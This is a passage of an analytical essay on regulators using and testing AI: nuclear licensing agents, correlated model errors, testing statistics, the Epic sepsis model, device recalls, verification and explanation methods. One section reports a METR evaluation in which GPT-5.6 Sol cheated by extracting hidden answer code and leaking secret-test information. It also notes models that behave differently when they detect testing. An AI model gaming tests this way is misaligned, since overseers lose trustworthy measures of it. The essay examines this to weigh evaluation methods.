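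The department added that AI could cut both drafting and review times by as much as 50%. That figure appears to come from *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), which gives it as a potential saving, not a measured one. The report is a plan for testing a different tool, made by Microsoft. The test looks sensible. Safety analysts would compare the AI's version of a safety document for a real test facility with the approved version, which they had no part in producing, and department staff would later conduct a mock review.

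The NRC's own staff have had a chatbot called SimplifAI since August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that it runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions using the agency's documents. The agency's public inventory lists only four uses of AI, but its chief data officer told FedScoop that staff had combined many uses into those entries and that most were still pilots. The agency states in *How We Are Using AI* that AI is no substitute for professional judgement, but it plans to use AI fairly close to the core of its work. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists generative AI for writing first drafts and for reviewing licence renewals, applications to increase a reactor's power, and reactors that repeat an earlier design.

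Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), researchers at two national laboratories, went further in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*. They built one set of AI agents to act for an applicant and another for the NRC, and staged a mock review of fault-detection software. In one exchange the regulator's agent asked about false-alarm rates and accepted the response after one follow-up question, all within two minutes. The NRC's formal process for such questions typically takes 60 to 90 days. In another exchange the agent found that nobody independent had checked the applicant's test reports, so it drafted a formal request and left it for a person to approve.

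For accountability, the protocol stores every message permanently in a shared record and requires a named person to sign anything legally binding. Claims must cite their sources because, as Dave and colleagues put it, "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination." These rules provide access to the record and a responsible person, which is more than many human reviews can offer. But each side chooses its own models, and the protocol doesn't prevent both from choosing the same one.

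### The FCA as an "agentic regulator"

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in Britain, intends to become an "agentic regulator", one that uses AI agents in its own supervision. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said this in a speech, National Law Review (2026) reports. The Mills Review had recommended the change earlier in the year.

The FCA will take over the anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 legal and accounting firms in 2028, and is building AI tools to oversee them. It also plans a "first responder" agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions. Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the FCA receives a billion rows of data a day and would use AI alongside its supervisors' judgement. According to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven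 plan to modernise financial regulation*, the FCA will also use generative AI to review documents, while keeping human decisions at the core of regulatory action.

Nobody could read a billion rows a day, so without the agent, supervisors would probably rely on a mixture of samples, simpler automatic alerts and tip-offs. The agent could easily do better than that. But supervisors will apply their judgement mainly to the firms it flags. A named official can answer for the decision to fine one of those firms, but it is much less clear who is accountable when the agent overlooks a firm, because quite possibly nobody will have decided anything about it.

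National Law Review reports that the FCA requires senior managers at the firms it supervises to be personally accountable for their firms' AI, and expects firms to stress-test their systems, keep fallback options, and understand how far they rely on a single model. These would be good rules for the FCA too. The last matters most if the FCA and the firms buy from the same few suppliers, because the regulator's model may then fail to detect the same problems as the firms' models.

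### When both sides miss the same flaw

A second check, like the blood test added to the Drug A model, helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose the applicant's system and the reviewer's system each miss a flaw with probability *p*. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. By definition, *r* is the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives

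P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation *r* | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Suppose an application has 200 flaws, and the applicant's and the agency's AI systems each miss 10% of flaws. The applicant's system finds 180 and leaves 20. If the two systems' misses are unrelated, the agency's system finds 18 of those and two get through. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, it finds nine and 11 get through. The agency's system still misses 10% of flaws in general, but it misses 55% of those that reach it. The agency could be surprised by this even after testing its system thoroughly, because the applicant has already removed the flaws that are easy for both systems to find.

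The table also shows that better models may not solve the problem. Two systems that each miss 5% of flaws, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, let through more flaws than two systems that each miss 10% independently.

No one seems to have measured this correlation for flaws in licence applications, but measurements on other tasks suggest that it could be high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models were more alike in their errors if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were individually more accurate. Buying from a different company should therefore help somewhat, but perhaps less each year as the models improve.

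*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports an even higher figure on legal questions, with models that answered incorrectly picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If there were three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would match only a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

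In the same study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A single model's objection can be enough to make a person look, so a reviewer doesn't have to decide by majority. If an agency ran many models and investigated every disagreement, very few errors would get past all of them. But its staff would also have to investigate many false alarms, which would use up much of the time the models had saved.

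*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These numbers should not be used in the formula above, because they are based on how far forecasts were from the outcome, not on whether a system overlooked a flaw. Two forecasters who both say 50% will also make identical errors whatever happens, even if they have never influenced each other. Still, the higher correlations among models suggest that an AI reviewer paired with an AI applicant gives less protection than two people with the same individual error rates.

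A regulator could reduce this problem by using a different kind of check, such as its own physics simulation, or by having an engineer read the source documents without seeing the AI's summary. It could also measure the problem by planting known flaws in a mock application and running both systems on it. If there were 400 planted flaws and each system missed 10% of them, both would miss about four of the same flaws if their misses were unrelated, and about 22 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. A fairly cheap trial could detect that difference. The Department of Energy plans an AI agent to check AI-written documents against NRC guidance before anyone submits them, and that agent would be a natural one to test first.

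### Speed and independence

Supporters of faster licensing have a strong case. NuScale, an American company, spent over $500 million and two million working hours preparing its small reactor design for certification, and had to answer more than 4,000 questions. Sinha Roy and colleagues put the NRC's effort at more than 250,000 staff hours and about two million pages. If a reactor isn't built because the review costs too much, and a coal plant runs in its place, that also causes harm. Dave and colleagues argue that hiring won't fix this, because the NRC takes 148 days on average to recruit someone. They argue that AI could give experts more time for difficult questions.

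Dave and colleagues' estimate of the savings is less certain than it looks. They calculate that human staff would need $89 million and 42 months to deal with 4,000 questions, and that communicating agents would reduce this to between $21 million and $44 million and 15 months. That result depends on the share of work that AI can take over, which is their own estimate. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) includes a slide that compares a projected $28 million with NuScale's $500 million, although the fair comparison is with the $89 million. They also report that 95% of 1,236 documents from past reviews involved nothing that blocked progress, which they take as a sign that agents could handle much of the traffic. But a language model sorted those documents, and a question that causes no delay may still be important. NuScale redesigned the valves of its emergency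 cooling system during the NRC's review. Dave and colleagues count this as a cause of expensive rework, but it was also a change to a safety system while outsiders were still asking about it.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, argues in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to supply AI data centres with electricity sooner, and that regulators are losing their independence in the process. It also objects to using AI to generate licensing documents, because much of the value of a safety analysis comes from the work engineers do to produce it.

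Recent events in the United States partly support the criticism. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s because the previous agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to speed up approval of designs that the energy or defence departments had already tested. A month later the president dismissed an NRC commissioner. The demonstration with the 208-page document fits this policy closely, since the energy department, which promotes nuclear power, paid for a tool that turns the department's own safety documents into NRC applications.

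The NRC reviewed NuScale's material at about eight pages per staff hour. If a similar review had to fit into 18 months instead of 42, the same number of staff would have to review about 19 pages an hour, and applicants who can produce a chapter in a day will probably submit more pages. Staff under that pressure would find it hard not to let an AI do the first reading. Both kinds of independence would then decline. Reviewers would have less freedom to say no, which is AI Now's concern, and their errors would be less statistically independent of the applicant's because they would rely on systems more likely to share the applicant's mistakes. None of this proves that any reactor the NRC approves will be less safe, since a deadline can force an agency to drop pointless questions and the commission still makes the final decision.

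Supporters can answer that AI would free the time reviewers need for an independent look. This depends on the agency keeping enough experienced reviewers. The executive order anticipates staff cuts at the NRC, although it allows the teams that license new reactors to grow.

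## Whether testing finds the failures that matter

People who would trust a model on its test results alone and people who also want to understand it both support testing, but they disagree about how much a good result proves. A model can pass thousands of tests and still fail in the cases where failure does the most harm, and the testers may not know which cases those are.

### How many clean trials it takes

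Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of cases and testers try it on *n* independent ones. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they see none, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, every *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the highest failure rate they can't rule out is about 3/*n*. If they see one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

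| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The first two rows are practical for many models and the third for some. The last row is the standard for the most critical functions of an aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for flight control as one failure in a billion working hours. Three billion hours of testing would take one machine about 340,000 years, and 1,000 machines running day and night more than three centuries.

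Aviation authorities require developers to test flight software and also to trace it back to stated requirements at every stage. Levy and Perl write that nobody has attributed an airliner crash to a failure in software certified this way. That claim depends on counting only departures from the specification as failures, since the software in the two 737 MAX crashes largely did what its designers had specified. Still, advocates of interpretable models can fairly point out that engineers want to know how a system works, as well as how it performs, when failures must be extremely rare.

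The 3/*n* rule also requires independent trials. If 30,000 biopsy images come from only 300 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 300 independent trials would. The upper limit on the failure rate is then closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

### When future cases differ from the tested ones

The most important assumption in testing is that future cases will resemble the tested ones. A licensing model might always fail on one rare kind of application, which makes up 1 in 100,000 cases. A test of 30,000 cases has a 74% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the testers correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If a change in the law a year later raises that kind of application to 1 case in 100, the same model will fail 100 times as often as the limit the testers reported.

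This is a simple case of distribution shift, and testing more of the old cases would hardly have helped. The testers needed to know that this kind of application was special, and someone who understood either the model or the law could have told them.

Models can also succeed in tests by relying on accidental cues. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. About a third of the images from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Networks could identify an image's institution almost perfectly, and that alone was a good guide to whether it showed pneumonia. The area under the curve (AUC), the ranking score also used in the 2015 study of pneumonia deaths, was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions but only 0.82 at a third, where guessing would score 0.5. Testing on new images from the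 original institutions wasn't enough because they contained the same cue.

Two models with the same test score may behave differently in use. In a 2020 paper, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described training sets of networks on the same data, varying only the random numbers that started the training. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary tests but differed much more on harder ones, such as eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who retrains a model and gets the same score therefore can't assume it will behave the same way, which is a good reason for a regulator to approve one particular version.

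### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model to warn staff about patients likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic put the model's AUC at 0.76 to 0.83.

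Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and they compared those scores with whether the patient went on to develop sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). About one alert in eight was correct. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't already given timely antibiotics.

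Most of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model came from how Epic defined success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after doctors had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. But Epic's method could count warnings about sepsis that doctors had already noticed, which are of little use to a hospital.

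The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions could partly reflect that suspicion. The predictor would look useful in old records but be much less useful to a doctor who wanted an early warning.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced the alerts, but it would also have missed more cases. It wouldn't have changed the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds. The model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

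Both sides can use this case. The model was a form of logistic regression, so anyone with access to its weights could have seen that antibiotics counted toward its output. But reading the weights wouldn't have revealed the problem with the billing codes. The researchers measured the failure without looking inside the model, though they did so three years after its release.

### What changed in the second version

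Epic replaced the regression with a model that combines many decision trees, which is harder to follow. Epic also addressed the earlier problems with the predictors and the definition of sepsis, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Epic's own tests gave an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after the updated model went live. At each site, they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

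| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's figures proved accurate. The new model, which was harder to follow, also performed better in use than the old one at all four sites. This is evidence against the idea that only a model that is easy to follow can be relied on outside the laboratory.

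But a single approved threshold might work much less well at one hospital than at another. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is. At the Oregon hospital, 6.4% of patients had sepsis, the model raised no alert for 88% of those without it, and 26% of alerts were correct. If only 1.8% of patients had sepsis, as at MetroHealth, and the model flagged the same shares of patients with and without it, about 8% of alerts would be correct.

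An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended on those orders. The model could therefore have helped create the cases that seemed to confirm its predictions, a problem that is hard to avoid once a model is in use. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't rise after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. The study also didn't examine whether fewer patients died.

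### Validation and recalls of authorised devices

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found that companies had reported clinical performance studies at the time of approval for about half of the AI medical devices that the FDA has authorised. For a quarter of the devices, the documents stated that nobody had done such a study. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), under which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

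If testing finds important failures, devices that companies tested on patients or patient records should have problems less often. Two studies of recalls suggest they do, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for factors such as medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The type of company therefore seemed to matter more than validation.

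Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalls among 903 devices, with half of the recalls occurring within 458 days of approval. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one, but much of that gap disappears after adjusting for other differences. For a typical radiology system, they estimate a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Hardware likely explains part of the original gap, because manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of standalone software.

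Ren and colleagues also estimate that devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the risk of devices with a study. The interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect or a lower risk.

Neither study can show that testing prevents failures, since companies that pay for clinical studies may also write better software. Recalls also happen only after somebody notices a problem, so a model that misses one tumour in 20 might never be recalled. In Ren and colleagues' study, the most common type of problem with recalled devices concerned how people used them. Testing the software alone would probably have missed those problems, which supports the FDA's advice to test the model and its user together.

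### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

A sepsis model is used to answer the same question every 15 minutes, and the correct answer eventually becomes known. A language model might be used for tasks as different as summarising a letter and checking a safety report. A toolkit for financial supervisors from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, as summarised by Mondaq, warns that generative AI may be hard to predict, explain and test. Developers specify the rules of conventional software in advance, but nobody can specify rules for everything a generative model might write.

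Marking the tests is slow. If a person needs 15 minutes to compare a summary with the original letters, 30,000 trials take 7,500 hours, which is more than four years' work for one person. The markers also make mistakes. If they notice only 80% of the bad summaries, finding none in *n* trials supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 3.75/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so the agency needs 37,500 trials to make the same claim.

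Small changes in wording can also affect test results. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor changes to the form of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. They conclude that regulators who rely on benchmarks could approve unsafe systems. This is a fair warning about fixed lists of questions, but testers can vary the wording too, although doing so requires more trials.

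Suppliers also replace these models often. Suppose an agency checks 2,000 outputs a month and finds no errors, but the supplier changes the model every month. The agency never has more than 2,000 trials of the current version, so the best it can claim is a failure rate below about 1 in 670. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would have to keep one version for 15 months and still find no errors. Results from earlier versions are some evidence about the next one, but D'Amour's networks show why the agency shouldn't simply pool results across versions.

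Sometimes testers can't agree on what counts as passing. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

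The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, its early submissions contained hidden code that exposed information about the secret tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
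|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a regulator that wants to know whether the model will do a job properly. But someone worried about what the model *could* do may learn more from the attempts that broke the rules. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced different figures.

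A developer may also have some control over what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Rost notes that some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Even many trials without a failure are weak evidence of how these models behave in ordinary use.

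### Local tests, stated limits and fixed versions

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to test the model where people will use it. This takes more data when the important cases are rarer. To estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs around 370 patients with sepsis. In the 2026 study, 3.3% of encounters involved sepsis, so at that rate the hospital would need data from about 11,000 encounters. MetroHealth has that many in six or seven weeks, but a small rural hospital could need years.

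Another remedy is to state the model's limits and keep it within them. Aviation regulators have developed this idea further than most. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that a system works within its declared operational domain, the conditions its developer says it is designed for. EASA also ties the effort it expects to how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies all its output.

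A model's stated limits can exclude many of the patients it is meant to find. Epic advises hospitals not to use its second model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The AUC of 0.82 therefore doesn't cover those patients. Although the limit is disclosed, a reader who saw only the AUC would miss it.

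Freezing a model version lets evidence about it accumulate, but it can also keep a bad model in use. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still running Epic's first model.

Monitoring should catch some of what earlier tests missed, but it depends on people reporting problems. Ren and colleagues looked for reports on 43 recalled devices in an American adverse event database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no match in either source for 22 of the devices. Some reports may exist under other product names. Even so, a regulator that waited for signals in those sources might have missed about half of the devices that manufacturers went on to recall.

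### Proofs about small networks

For some small networks, engineers can prove that a particular failure never happens. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs about the aircraft and five outputs.

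Engineers first write down a property, such as that the network never outputs "no turn needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, so fixing which neurons do which reduces the network to linear arithmetic. A program then searches for an input that breaks the property, ruling out huge numbers of these neuron combinations at once. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those no tester would have thought of. The standard set has 186 such checks. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

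A proof of this kind doesn't need the assumption behind 3/*n*, because it holds for every case within the range, whichever ones turn up later. It also partly satisfies people who want to understand the network, since they learn something certain about it without following its calculations.

However, the method is hard to scale. Levy and Perl say it becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, although newer tools have proved narrow properties of larger networks. MathWorks presents a related method from Collins Aerospace that divides the range of inputs into regions and proves a limit on the network's error in each one. If each input is divided into ten slices, there are 100,000 regions to check with five inputs and 10²⁰ with 20, unless large regions can be checked whole. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* examined how such methods could help in approving AI for aircraft.

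Engineers must also be able to state the property they want to prove. They can do that for two aircraft on a collision course, but nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels amount to stage 3 scarring in a liver, so nobody can prove that AIM-NASH recognises them. One problem in the 2026 competition does address distribution shift. The task is to prove that a network correctly reads every version of a handwritten digit that a second network can generate within set limits. Such a proof covers only the changes that the second network can produce.

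Levy and Perl propose a compromise in which a public authority would first decide what failure rate is acceptable and over what range of inputs. They say no major AI framework currently does this. A statistical tool would then estimate the model's failure rate by making small random changes to known inputs. On the small ACAS Xu networks, the tool's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

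Separating the public decision from the measurement is a good idea whatever tool people use, but this tool is less convincing for very rare failures. It assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this isn't always true. The version that covers a whole category of inputs limits its error with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 180 million trials to get within 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Testing small random changes to old cases also doesn't show how the model will handle a new kind of case.

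### Where EASA's guidance stands

In 2021, EASA wrote that the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on "unseen operational data" (Aviation Today, 2021). It proposed "learning assurance", which means checking the data and the training process as well as the finished model, and opening the black box "as much as practicable". EASA thus asks for more than test results but doesn't insist that a person be able to trace each output.

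EASA's guidance is still developing. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft of its last planned concept paper, which extends the guidance to more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. EASA's summary of its work for a conference that September mentioned neither the second proposal nor any final rules. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA tells developers what they must achieve, but that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for doing so.

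### The records that would settle it

Much of this disagreement is about how much a model's performance in use differs from its score before approval, which people could measure. The first of the two Epic models fell from between 0.76 and 0.83 to 0.63 at Michigan, while the second roughly matched its developer's figures. Two models from one company are too few to generalise from.

A useful record would list, for each approved version, the score the company reported and the score the model achieved in use, with success defined the same way for both. It would also include the kinds of cases the model handled, the failures people found, and whether experts could understand how it worked. If opaque models usually performed about as well in use as in tests, the case for insisting on interpretable ones would be much weaker. If they fell short more often than interpretable models, or failed in worse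 ways, advocates of interpretability would have the evidence they now mostly lack. Looking inside models might also prove useful if it predicted which ones would fall short.

This wouldn't take an enormous number of models. If the gap between the two scores varies by about 0.08 from one model to another (an invented figure), around 110 opaque models and 110 interpretable ones would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.03. The FDA alone has cleared 1,357 AI devices, but according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, hardly any have been prospectively evaluated on patient outcomes.

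Companies have little reason to publish a score that might be worse than the one they used to get approval. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. If regulators required those data in a standard form and published them, each renewal would add another comparison to the public record.

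## Whether explanations show how the model reached its output

Testing a model, however thoroughly, can't show which facts about a firm led an agency to refuse it. An accurate post-hoc explanation could, and the agency might then not need to replace an opaque model with an interpretable one. Banks already use such explanations, and Europe's draft rules for medicine factories call for them. Researchers have tested the accuracy of these explanations in several ways.

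### How to divide up a risk score

Feature attribution assigns each model input a share of the responsibility for the output. One of the most popular methods, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

The waste firm, for example, scored 41%, above the agency's limit of 30%. Suppose the model uses only three facts: the fire in 2023, the two late reports and the firm's small size. An average-sized firm with no fire and no late reports would score 10%, which leaves 31 points to explain. The method runs the model on every combination of the refused firm's facts and the ordinary firm's (the scores are invented).

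| Facts taken from the refused firm | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Fire | 22% |
| Late reports | 14% |
| Small size | 12% |
| Fire and late reports | 34% |
| Fire and small size | 26% |
| Late reports and small size | 16% |
| All three | 41% |

The fire raises the score by 12 points, from 10% to 22%, if it is the first fact added, and by 25 points, from 16% to 41%, if it is the last. No order is more correct than another, so the method averages the fire's contribution over all six.

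| Order | Fire | Late reports | Small size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, reports, size | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Fire, size, reports | 12 | 15 | 4 |
| Reports, fire, size | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| Reports, size, fire | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Size, fire, reports | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| Size, reports, fire | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **18** | **9** | **4** |

The averages add up to the 31 points. For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

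φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*B* and *i*) − *v*(*B*)],

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders, *B* is the set of inputs that go in before *i*, and *v* is the model's score. With 20 inputs there are more than a million mixtures, so the software usually estimates the average from a sample.

The arithmetic is right, but the result could still mislead the firm. The first table gives 26% for a firm with the fire and the small size but no late reports, so the firm would have got its licence without them. But the late reports account for only nine points in the explanation, so the firm might conclude that it would have scored 32% without them and still been refused. The nine points understate the effect for this firm because they are an average that includes firms that never had a fire, for which late reports matter much less.

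The shares also depend on which ordinary firm the agency uses for comparison. If it uses an ordinary *small* firm, which scores 12%, then size accounts for no points, the fire for 19.5 and the late reports for 9.5. An agency could use this comparison to hide how its model treats small firms, even though every number it published would be correct.

### Maps that stayed the same when the model changed

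For images, an explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of map by replacing a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a lot. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed.

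A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it then does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

These maps had looked convincing because they outlined the bird or the digit in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training, produces strikingly similar images. A reviewer who only checks whether a map highlights something sensible therefore can't tell whether the map depends on the model.

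Two other methods, GradCAM and maps based on simple gradients, passed both tests. Simple gradients measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible in the maps after the researchers had randomised many layers, but pixels that had counted for the answer in earlier maps could now count against it, and vice versa.

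Later studies gave more encouraging results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responds to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the original tests depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew what a correct map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. That doesn't make it reliable in general, but it suggests that any method is better tested on cases where somebody already knows the answer.

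The overlay that pathologists see in AIM-NASH seems to avoid this problem. It shows the marks the tool uses to calculate its score, so pathologists don't need a separate method to infer what affected the score.

### Why explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where, according to the first explanation, a bankruptcy made refusal more likely, while according to the second it made refusal less likely.

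Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, or whether they raised or lowered the model's output. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

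Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they may answer different questions. Changing one fact at a time would lower the waste firm's score by 25 points for the fire, 15 for the late reports and 7 for its size. The Shapley values for the same facts are 18, 9 and 4. Both sets are correct, but someone may choose whichever suits their argument, or mistake one for the other.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to train models so that explanation methods agree more about them, with a setting that controls how much. This might help staff who don't know which explanation to believe. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate unless the methods also pass tests with known answers.

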